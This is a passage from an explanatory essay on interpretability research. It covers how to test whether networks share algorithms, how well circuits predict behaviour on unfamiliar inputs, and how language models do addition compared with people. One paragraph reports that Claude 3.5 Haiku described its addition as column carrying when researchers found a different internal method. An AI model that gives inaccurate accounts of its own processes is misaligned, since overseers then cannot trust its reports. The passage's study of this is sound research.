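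Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. When the researchers compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token in ordinary text with how it identifies parts of speech, the score was 0.48, higher than the average for two different ways of sorting a list. Sun and Toneva also explain that the level at which the test compares two algorithms depends on which alterations the researchers make. Someone who made only tiny changes might conclude that two networks used different algorithms when they differed only in a detail.

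Researchers can't apply the test directly to a person, because it requires making variants of both systems. To make variants of the person's brain, they would have to find parts that don't affect a judgment, alter them safely and repeatedly, and record the results in detail. They could run half of the test by making variants of the network and comparing them with recordings from the person. But brain recordings are noisy and incomplete, and the network would almost certainly resemble its own variants more than it resembled the recordings. That result would be weak evidence about whether the person used the same algorithm.

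Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, transfers activity from one network into another and tests whether the second then behaves as the first would have. When researchers can't intervene in one of the two systems, as is common with brains, he trains the transfer with an additional goal meant to make it depend on information that causes behaviour. This needs less access to a person than Sun and Toneva's test does, but it still needs recordings that capture the relevant steps.

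### How many interventions a claim needs

Even with full access to a network, researchers can try only a limited number of swaps. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how many they need to establish a claim about how a network works. The answer depends on a quantity called D*. This is the average amount of information that each intervention gives for distinguishing the real mechanism from the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. If researchers accept a probability α of asserting the claim when it is false, and want a method that is sure to assert it in the end when it is true, they need on average at least

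log(1/α) / D*

interventions. The logarithm is the natural one, and D* is in units called nats. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, the minimum is 3.0/0.01, or about 300 interventions.

We can work out D* ourselves for a simple claim. Suppose researchers say that swapping the activations of two particular attention heads has the predicted effect more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, D* is about 0.017 and they need at least 180 swaps. If the true rate is 91%, D* is about 0.0006 and they need at least 5,200. The claim is true in both cases, but establishing it takes many more swaps when the true rate is only just above 90%.

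If D* is zero, no number of interventions is enough to tell two algorithms apart. This happens when two systems always give the same outputs and only the outputs are observed, as with Buller's two procedures for the same function. Buller and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback connections and one without, whose outputs followed the same probabilities after a fixed delay, so nobody could tell them apart from those outputs. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

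He and colleagues then studied how much equally accurate networks differ internally. They trained 30 networks with six hidden units each to read a string of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 were always right. The researchers let a network read three digits, replaced the activations of some hidden units with the ones it produced after reading a different three digits, and let it read on. If the replaced units carried the running answer, the final answer should fit the digits that supplied the new activations. The smallest set of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

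Networks can use different numbers of units and still run the same algorithm. One might store the running answer in two units and another in three, while both reverse it whenever they read a 1. Sun and Toneva mention earlier research on Pythia that found circuits in larger models need more components even when researchers interpret them the same way. The 30 networks therefore show that equal accuracy doesn't determine which parts are involved, a weaker claim than the title *Same behavior, different mechanism* might suggest.

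He and colleagues also tested claims about how seven language models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, do tasks such as recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. Each claim was that some set of attention heads, no larger than a given size, was enough to carry the answer with a stated success rate. Before testing each claim, they registered it along with a prediction of how many interventions it would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range.

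This is more careful than the common practice of trying a circuit on a batch of prompts and reporting the score. He and colleagues found that when a claim was false by half a percentage point, the common practice still accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Negative claims take more testing to certify. To show that no pair of heads was enough, they had to rule out every pair in the model, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

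None of the 220 claims describes a whole algorithm. If two heads carry the name of a capital, we know where the answer passes through the model, but not how the model computed it or whether people find it the same way. To certify a claim about a whole algorithm, researchers would need to know which other algorithms the network might be running, because D* depends on the nearest one that would make the claim false.

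A certificate also covers only the kind of inputs the researchers sampled. For the claim that an adding machine carries from every column, D* is zero if all the swaps come from two-digit sums. A million of these swaps would not distinguish the carrying adder from the short-carry adder, but five random three-digit sums would have about a 97% chance of telling them apart.

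## Whether knowing the mechanism predicts behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Nobody understands a language model as thoroughly as an engineer can understand the short-carry adder. Researchers may know one or two of its intermediate steps, usually from swaps on familiar inputs, and those steps might work differently on unfamiliar ones. A few groups have tested whether such partial knowledge still helps predict what a network will do.

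### Is the answer right?

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model's answers would be right. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta, and gave it five tasks. One was a version of the John and Mary task. The others were judging whether a price lay between two limits, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to pretend to know nothing about Harry Potter.

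For each task, earlier research had proposed at least one intermediate variable that affects the answer. In the city task, the variable is the country, which the model seems to compute as it processes the last part of the city's name. Huang and colleagues located these variables with distributed alignment search, which uses interchange interventions, and then used a method they call counterfactual simulation. Suppose a new question is about Osaka and the model answers "Japan".

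1. Record the values that represent the country while the model processes the question about Osaka.
2. Take a familiar question that the model answered correctly, such as one about Lyon, and run it again with the recorded values swapped in.
3. See whether the answer changes from "France" to "Japan".
4. Repeat this with other familiar questions. The score is the share of swaps after which the model answers "Japan".

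A high score suggests that the model reached its answer through its usual step, so the answer is probably right. If the model said "Japan" only because of something else in the prompt, most of the swaps should fail. The score can be calculated without knowing where Osaka is.

Value probing takes less computation. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise each country from the variable's values on familiar questions. The score for a new question is the highest probability the classifier gives to any country. For example, the score is high if the values clearly belong with those for Japan, and low if they fall between those for Japan and Korea.

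Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that ignore causal roles. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own answer. The other is a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the prompt's last token. Each percentage below is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, first on familiar inputs and then on changed ones. Guessing would score 50%. The confidence column gives the best of four versions.

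| Task and change | Confidence | Last-token classifier | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: another currency sign | 80% → 63% | 96% → 63% | 89% → 78% | 91% → 86% |
| John and Mary: Chinese names | 94% → 77% | 82% → 61% | 80% → 61% | over 99% → over 99% |
| Cities: examples all from Suriname | 84% → 74% | 90% → 86% | 60% → 65% | 91% → 93% |
| Exams: a misleading extra option | 81% → 77% | 80% → 69% | 80% → 77% | 79% → 81% |
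| Harry Potter: reworded question | 68% → 74% | 94% → 65% | 77% → 65% | 92% → 77% |

The last-token classifier did best on familiar inputs in the price and Harry Potter tasks, but its score fell by about 30 percentage points on unfamiliar inputs in both. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried, and its advantage grew as the model's accuracy fell. When the examples in the city task came from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and the confidence method and counterfactual simulation both scored 93%. With examples from Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time, and the confidence method scored 74%, while counterfactual simulation still scored 93%.

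This is good evidence that knowing a causal step helps on inputs that differ from those used to find it. But Huang and colleagues changed only details that should make no difference, such as the currency sign, and kept the method of solution the same. A flood is a harder test because it changes what the council's model has to judge. Counterfactual simulation also requires running the model on the new input and examining its activations, so the council could use it to pass doubtful letters to an officer, but not to list in advance the kinds of letter to worry about.

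Locating a variable precisely isn't enough to predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues found that predictions generally improved with interchange intervention accuracy, but stopped improving once it was close to perfect. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but were still poor predictors. The researchers think the model computed these variables easily whether or not it went on to answer correctly.

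### Which rule did the network learn?

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) predicted how networks would behave on unfamiliar inputs without examining how the networks processed those inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets "true" or "false". Half of the training strings had correctly nested brackets, such as (()), and were labelled "true". The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as (())), and were labelled "false".

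A network could get every training string right either by checking that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones or by checking that the brackets nest. The two rules disagree about strings such as `)(`, which has one of each bracket in the wrong order, and the training data contained no such strings. Every network got at least 99% of familiar strings right. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, 66 networks gave the counting answer every time, 28 gave the nesting answer at least 90% of the time, and many were in between.

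On unfamiliar strings, another 18 networks answered "true" whenever the first bracket was an opening one. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets about half of the "false" ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, someone could have correctly described how these networks handled every familiar string and still wrongly predicted their answers on unfamiliar ones.

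To predict which rule a network had learned, Li and colleagues recorded how much attention each of its attention heads gave to every position in a string when the network classified the string. A string breaks the nesting rule at any position where it has had more closing brackets than opening ones so far. In "())(" this happens at the third bracket. Some heads consistently gave all such positions more attention than the others, or gave them all less. Li and colleagues guessed that a network with a head that did this on familiar strings would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones.

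Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, the guess was right for 96% of those with such a head. A network counted as following the rule if it gave the nesting answer more than half the time. But about a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head. On Huang and colleagues' ranking measure, the heads scored 85% for networks not used to fit the predictor.

Li and colleagues made an even more accurate prediction, scoring 95%, from the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of the penalty on large weights used in training. When they tested it on networks trained with a combination of layers and penalty that it had not been fitted to, its score fell to 54%, while the prediction from inspecting the heads scored 73%. Looking inside the networks was therefore most useful when there was no record of similar ones.

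A second experiment used 79 larger networks that turned English statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the question begins with "does". A network can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Some networks had an attention head that concentrated on the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences. These networks were more likely to form unfamiliar questions correctly, and the head scored 76% as a predictor of this.

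### Predicting from a part the network doesn't use

Li and colleagues then checked whether the networks needed these heads by making the heads attend equally to every position. In the question experiment, this changed behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the networks followed the rule about as well without the head that predicted it. Other heads may have served the same function, or the head may have been a side effect of learning the rule.

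In the bracket networks, some heads always attended more to the positions that broke the nesting rule, and removing their attention pattern made networks less likely to follow the rule. Other heads attended more to either those positions or the rest, depending on how the string ended. These heads were about as good a sign that a network followed the rule, but removing their pattern made networks more likely to follow it, so they apparently worked against the rule.

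However, Li and colleagues sorted these heads by what they did on unfamiliar strings, which someone making a prediction would not know. When they sorted the heads by what they did on familiar strings instead, removing either kind tended to weaken the nesting rule. The claim that a useful sign can work against the rule therefore depends on how the heads are sorted, and the question experiment is better evidence that a sign need not be a cause.

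Smoke from a chimney likewise shows that someone has lit a fire, though the smoke doesn't heat the house. If a correlate of the algorithm is sometimes enough, researchers may be able to predict a network's behaviour without the difficult work of locating each step. The result shows that evidence about the algorithm can come from parts of the network that don't carry it out. It doesn't show that the algorithm is irrelevant, because the prediction still depended on there being a rule to detect.

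It is hard to know which correlates to trust. Li and colleagues could check theirs because they had hundreds of networks and had already tested them all on unfamiliar inputs. The council has only one model. It could train many versions and test them on made-up letters about floods, but that would directly test how they handle floods, and the correlate might not hold for the next kind of unfamiliar letter.

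### Do circuits hold on new inputs?

Making attention uniform in the bracket networks lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had a large effect on unfamiliar ones. A part can therefore matter much more on unfamiliar inputs than tests on familiar ones suggest. Several studies from 2026 test whether a circuit found on one kind of input still works on another, and their results conflict.

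*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) looked for the connections that GPT-2 uses to make verbs agree with their subjects, one sentence at a time. The circuits for two sentences shared only about 13% of the connections found in either. On the second sentence, the whole network favoured a plural verb by 12 percentage points, but the first sentence's circuit favoured a singular verb by 22.

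Other circuits transferred well. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studied anchoring, the tendency for a number mentioned earlier to pull an estimate towards it. Circuits for low anchors worked almost as well on high anchors, and vice versa, while random sets of connections did much worse. Circuits transferred less reliably between a base model and a version trained to follow instructions.

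Circuits that look different may also do much the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits for verb agreement from five models, using words of different frequencies. Circuits for common and rare words differed, but only about as much as circuits from separate samples of equally common words, so much of the difference seems to have come from the extraction process. It is therefore risky to infer that a network has changed its algorithm because its circuit has changed.

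The more useful question for trust is whether a network does better when it uses its familiar circuit. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in words. Anyone who can work out 44 + 22 can also work out "forty-four plus twenty-two", but the median model got 87% right in digits and only 36% in English words, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

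For each format, the researchers estimated how much each unit contributed to the answer and took the top 1% as the circuit. Of all the units in either the English or the digit circuit, about 15% were in both. The overlap with the digit circuit was 8% for Spanish and 7% for Italian, matching the order of the models' accuracy. Models whose English and digit circuits overlapped more also did better in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was weaker in Spanish, and in Italian it wasn't statistically significant.

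On individual sums, a model that barely used its digit circuit was almost always wrong, but one that used it heavily could be right or wrong. In the one model where de Varda and colleagues compared predictors of success, the model's uncertainty about its next word did about as well as circuit use in English and much better in Spanish. Circuit use still added information in all three languages.

De Varda and colleagues note that they identified which units a model uses, but not what procedure those units carry out. In Marr's terms, they found that the model's handling of two formats matches at the level of implementation. This match had some predictive value even though the algorithm was unknown, perhaps because units in the same network keep the same weights. A match between parts of a network and parts of a brain lacks this advantage because the two don't share weights.

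Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, applied a similar idea to 48 image classifiers. They extracted a circuit for each category of object and compared it across styles of picture. A classifier's score is

average similarity of circuits for the same category − average similarity of circuits for different categories.

If circuits for the same category, such as "dog", are 0.8 similar across styles, and circuits for different categories are 0.3 similar, the score is 0.5. On one benchmark, the classifiers' ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on unfamiliar styles. Ranking them by representational similarity analysis gave a correlation of only 0.14.

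Banerjee and colleagues also prove that their ranking approaches the true one as they sample more styles. But the proof assumes that classifiers with higher accuracy on unfamiliar styles have higher scores, which is most of what a sceptic would question. They support that assumption only with experiments.

### A public test

A contest now under way may provide better evidence about larger models. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether researchers can tell robust mathematical reasoning from shortcuts. AIMO, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is a competition for systems that solve olympiad problems. Entrants in the new challenge receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will fail on most of the changed versions.

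The changes include rewording the problem, renaming its variables, and adding irrelevant information or typos. Mathematicians have written the solutions as short programs, so the organisers can change the numbers in a problem and calculate the new answer. The organisers are keeping 30 of the 180 problems secret for the final test. With at least eight models, that would give about 240 predictions to score.

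Trials on selected problems suggest that strong models have such weaknesses. GPT-5.2 solved one problem every time, but only 60% of the time after the organisers reworded it. Typing errors lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on another from 60% to 30%. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how common such failures are.

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge organisers tried two simple methods on a sample of the data from one small model, where guessing would be right half the time. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations was right 58% of the time, and one based on the model's uncertainty as it reasoned was right 69% of the time. Both figures varied widely between parts of the sample. There are no results from entrants yet. The challenge's website lists the deadline as 25 October 2026 and the workshop as 11 December.

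The contest's rules allow entrants to use output probabilities as well as activations, so an entrant could win with a better measure of uncertainty, without having found an algorithm. To learn whether knowledge of the mechanism improved the score, the organisers would have to compare the winning method with the best one that used only outputs.

### Predicting from likeness to people

None of these experiments predicts a network's behaviour from how similar it is to people. Huang and colleagues compared a model's internal steps on new inputs with its own steps on familiar ones, much as comparative process tracing compares a stage in people with the same stage in rats. De Varda and colleagues compared two circuits in the same model. Li and colleagues did compare different networks, but they looked for signs of a rule and did not check whether the networks followed it using the same steps as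 people.

Researchers could use the 79 question networks to test whether a closer match to people's internal steps predicts agreement with people on unfamiliar sentences. English speakers move the main clause's auxiliary, so the networks that learned this rule agree with people on those sentences and the others don't. Before looking at the results on those sentences, researchers could rank the networks by how closely their internal steps match a psychological theory of how people form questions. They could then check whether this ranking predicts which networks agree with people better than a ranking based on behaviour on familiar sentences, and whether it predicts agreement at all.

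Researchers comparing a network with people would need a sufficiently detailed theory of how people build sentences, and psychologists still disagree about that. They would also need sentences on which people make mistakes. On the sentences that Li and colleagues used, the human answer is also the grammatical one, so a network could match people just by getting the grammar right. Many people lose track of sentences with several clauses inside one another, such as "The dog that the cat that the rat bit chased does bark".

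## Addition as a worked case

Psychologists disagree about how people build sentences, but there is little mystery about how a careful person adds long numbers on paper, because schools teach the method. If the digits in a column add up to t, and c is the carry coming into that column (0 for the units), the person writes the last digit of t + c and carries

⌊(t + c)/10⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. In 36 + 59, the units make 15, so the person writes 5 and carries 1. The tens then make 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and the answer is 95. Since we know the human steps this precisely, we can compare them with what researchers have found inside language models, work out which sums should cause trouble for each, and check the predictions against measurements.

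### How people add

Column addition breaks a long sum into short ones such as 6 + 9, but it doesn't specify how to do the short ones. Young children often count up from the larger number, in this case from nine to fifteen. In 1972, the psychologists Guy Groen and John Parkman found that first-graders took about 400 milliseconds longer for each extra unit in the smaller number, as we'd expect if they were counting up. Adults took only about 20 milliseconds longer per unit, which is far too fast for counting. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults recall the answer 95% of the time and count up the other 5%, since 5% of 400 is 20.

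Children also used a mixture of methods that these averages didn't show. In 1987, Robert Siegler looked at how children solved each problem and found that they counted on from the larger number only a little more than a third of the time, although their average times fit that method best. The rest of the time, they recalled the answer, guessed, counted from one, or changed the numbers, such as by turning 6 + 9 into 5 + 10.

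Adults have several methods for larger numbers as well. To add 36 and 59 in their heads, some add 30 and 50, then 6 and 9, and combine the results. Others add 60 to 36 and take away 1. So even for addition, we have to specify which human algorithm we mean. For long sums on paper, the choice is easier because column addition is the only method most people know.

### The Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models that had to add numbers from 0 to 99 without writing any steps. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Each model reads a number in this range as a single token, so it doesn't receive separate digits to put into columns.

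Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could describe much of how the models represent a number a with nine quantities. One is a itself. The others are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a hand on a dial that goes round once every T numbers. A point that circles while also moving along a straight line traces a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole representation a generalised helix.

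To add two numbers, the model combines their angles on each dial. Earlier researchers had found this method, the "Clock" algorithm, in tiny networks. For 36 + 59 it works like this:

| Numbers per turn | 36 | 59 | Combined angle | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The total is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
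| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The straight-line part of the representation is enough to rule out 195. This procedure has no step that corresponds to carrying. On the dial for 10, the extra full turn disappears, whereas a person would carry it to the tens column. The model gets the tens from the dial for 100, which handles each number as a whole.

Using several dials helps the method tolerate small errors. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the dial for 100 but 36° apart on the dial for 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tried adding with only the positions along the straight line. For totals below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

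To test whether the models actually use the helix, the researchers ran a version of the interchange intervention. They swapped in GPT-J's activations for a different first number and measured how much this raised the score of the new correct answer. At best, the real activations raised it by 8.34. Activations calculated from the nine-part formula raised it by 7.21, while those from a polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything.

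In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two numbers to the end of the prompt, a group of middle layers builds the helix for the total, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the middle layers do this. They suspect a trigonometric identity:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

For 36 and 59 on the dial for 10, this gives −0.65 − 0.35 = −1, the cosine of 180°, which is the correct angle for their sum. But the claim that GPT-J does this multiplication is still a guess. The evidence for the Clock algorithm is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, which may use other methods too.

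### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already given a quite different account of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3. They concluded that the models do arithmetic with many neurons that each apply a narrow rule of thumb, rather than by following a general algorithm or memorising every sum. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 36 + 59, one neuron might slightly raise the scores of totals in the nineties and another those of totals that end in 5, so 95 scores highest because both neurons raise it.

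Llama 3 8B needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, to do arithmetic nearly as well as it did with all its neurons. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule, then disabled the neurons for one rule at a time. On sums the rule applied to, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other sums. This is good evidence that the rules affect the answers. The matching of neurons to rules is looser. A neuron counted as following a rule if the sums that activated it most had at least a 60% overlap with the sums the rule covered, and the researchers had chosen the rules by looking at the neurons.

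The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. On one account, a neuron that responds to totals ending in 5 follows a rule of thumb, while on the other it reads the total's position in a cycle of 10. Nikankin and colleagues regard such repeating patterns as only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods in use. They still disagree about whether the parts form a single procedure.

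That disagreement matters for larger numbers, because a general procedure might extend to them, while a collection of rules will cover only the ranges the model has learned rules for. GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones, so the Clock may not extend to them either. In Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which used numbers up to 300, GPT-J got only 23% of additions right. We can't attribute the whole drop to the size of the numbers, however, because Kantamneni and Tegmark had added a prompt instruction that made the models much more accurate.

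### Rough size and last digit

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, seems to add two-digit numbers along parallel paths. When researchers traced how it adds 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the total at around 92 and another that used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5. Only one number near 92 ends in 5, so the model can answer 95 without carrying a digit.

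The researchers checked this by suppressing parts of the network. When they suppressed the parts that registered the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The answer stayed about the same size, but its last digit changed to what it would be if both numbers had ended in 9. When they suppressed the parts that registered the final 9 of 59, the model answered 91. The same reasoning predicts 92, so the description is not exact.

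When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. A person might have done it that way, but the researchers found a different method inside the model. The model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but it learned to add by whatever method gave good predictions. Nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method, so we can't rely on a model's account of its method in the way that Newell and Simon relied on people thinking aloud.

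Like the model, most adults know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15, and many use a rough estimate to check a total. But a person adding in columns could skip the estimate and still get the right answer, while the model needs it to find the tens.

### A mistake that looks like a forgotten carry

If a system finds the last digit separately from the rough size, its wrong answers should often be off by exactly ten. For 36 + 59, a rough estimate of 92 gives the correct answer, 95, because that is the nearest number ending in 5. An estimate of 89 would give 85, and an estimate of 101 would give 105.

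When GPT-J answered an addition problem with a wrong number, the number was ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. A child who forgets to carry also gets answers that are ten too low, such as 85 for 36 + 59, so a teacher who saw GPT-J's answers might think it needed more practice at carrying.

But a child can forget a carry only when the sum has one, as it does for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether GPT-J's answers were ten too low mainly on sums like these, and found no significant sign of it. They think the mistake arises when the model converts the helix into an answer, because numbers ten apart get similar scores. GPT-J might well answer 67 for 42 + 35, where there is no carry to forget. Someone who had seen only sums that need a carry could easily have concluded that the child and GPT-J were making the same error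 for the same reason.

### Long chains of carries

Some models read and write numbers one digit at a time, so they could add column by column. But they normally write the leftmost digit first, before writing the digits that determine the carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that such models look only one column ahead. For 147 + 293, this is enough to find the first digit of the answer, because 4 + 9 produces a carry whatever the units are. For 147 + 255, the middle digits add to 9, so the first digit depends on whether the units produce a carry. A system that looked only at the middle column would have to guess between 3 and 4.

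Baeumel and colleagues tested two models from 2023 and 2024, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, on five sets of 100 sums. Both struggled to find the first digit in sums such as 246 + 155, where a carry from the units passes through the middle column, and in sums such as 256 + 142, where nothing carries. For a person adding in columns, 256 + 142 is about as easy as a three-digit sum can be. While the models were writing the first digit, the researchers could read the last digit of the answer from the models' activations less than 24% of the time, so the models seemed to have little information about the units at that point.

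Their estimate of how often a one-column lookahead should succeed needs correcting. They treat the 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely and predict 97.4% accuracy on the first digit, close to what the models achieved. But ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9 and only one adds up to 0, so the prediction for random digits should be about 95%. Mistral scored 94.6% when given no worked example and 97.5% with one, and Gemma scored 97.1% and 98.0%. The models mostly did somewhat better than this heuristic predicts, which suggests that they get some information from digits further right. Their difficulty with middle digits that add up to 9 doesn't depend on this calculation.

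We can use the heuristic to predict where longer sums would go wrong. Take these two:

4,444,445 + 5,555,555 = 10,000,000

4,444,444 + 5,555,555 = 9,999,999

A person adding in columns carries seven times in the first sum and never in the second, so the second should be easier for them. In the second sum every column adds up to 9, so a system that looked only one column ahead would have to guess six times, including whether the answer has an eighth digit. It would get the whole answer right only once in 64 attempts. It would have to guess just as often in the first sum. The heuristic is too crude to expect exactly these figures from a real model, but it predicts trouble on sums that people find easier because they involve no carrying.

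### A carry of 0.98

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, examined a newer model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers. They could read the sum of a column's digits from its activations, ignoring the tens, with 98.6% accuracy, and the carry coming into the column with 96.8%. In this respect Qwen3-4B is much closer to column addition than GPT-J is. But it appears to keep the carry as a continuous quantity instead of a whole number. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on, this quantity is

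Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

The true carry is Φ rounded down. For example, if the next two columns make 14 and 11, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. A system that calculated Φ exactly would never make a mistake. Wen and colleagues propose that the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and so sometimes falls on the wrong side of a whole number.

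On this account, the chance of a mistake is almost zero when Φ is 1.5, about 2% when it is 1.9, and about 34% when it is 1.98. The measured errors fit this pattern fairly well, peaking near whole numbers, and the formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. For someone adding in columns, a carry that the digits to the right only just produce should be no harder than any other carry. People's mistakes should depend more on the number of columns and carries.

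Wen and colleagues also pushed the model's activations towards those typical of a higher or lower carry. Answers near a threshold changed after a smaller push than answers far from one. They got 96.0% of the digits right using the column sum read from the model and the true carry, but only 90.5% using the true column sum and the carry read from the model, so the carry was the weaker part. They caution that they haven't traced the whole computation.

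Both the noise account and the one-column lookahead predict that 256 + 142 is risky, since Φ for its first digit is 0.98. For 251 + 141, where Φ is 0.92, the lookahead still predicts a guess, but noise of the size found in Qwen3-4B would cause a mistake only about 5% of the time. Sums like 251 + 141 could therefore help show which account fits a given model.

Networks may still be able to learn to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained on suitably laid-out multiplication problems built an explicit representation of the carry. It suggests that large language models lack a systematic method because their training data never forced them to learn one. Most of the models in these studies are small by current standards, so their error rates don't show how well the leading systems of 2026 add.

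### When the model writes out the columns

A model that writes out its working can write that 6 and 9 make 15, put down 5, carry 1, and move to the tens. It can then read back each digit and carry, using the text as a person uses a sheet of paper. It can also start with the units, so it no longer has to predict a carry that it hasn't worked out.

| | Person adding in columns | Model answering at once | Model writing out columns |
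|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Addition, with occasional slips | Addition on most short sums | Addition, if each written step is right |
| Representation | Digits and whole carries | Dials, ranges and last digits, or column sums and a graded carry | Written digits and whole carries |
| Steps | Units first, one column at a time | Several partial answers combined, or the leading digit first | Units first, one column at a time |
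| Likely trouble | Many columns and carries | Poor estimates of size, or totals close to a carry | Digits copied wrongly or out of line |

The written steps can match the human algorithm even if the model uses a helix to work out that 6 and 9 make 15. People differ at this level too. One child recalls the fact and another counts on her fingers, but both are adding in columns. The hidden method can still affect which mistakes the model makes. If a model that tends to be out by ten writes 6 instead of 16 in the middle of a long sum, it will drop a carry, and the error will look just like a child's.

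When two numbers are added, each column is one of only 200 possible problems, because there are 100 pairs of digits and the carry is either 0 or 1. Researchers could test a model on all of them. If it got them all right, it would add numbers of any length correctly as long as it also kept the columns in line, copied each digit correctly and used the carry it had written. It could still fail at these steps on long numbers. Llama 3, for example, reads 147 as a single token, so it has to separate the digits before it can put them into columns.

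The written steps also have to produce the answer. A model can probably add 36 and 59 without them, so its working might play no part in the answer, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation. We can test this without looking inside the model by changing a carry in its working from 1 to 0 and letting it continue. If it is using the columns, its answer should now be 85. If it still writes 95, it has either corrected the carry or found the answer some other way. A sum with 40 digits makes a better test, because the model is much less likely to be able to produce the answer without the written steps.
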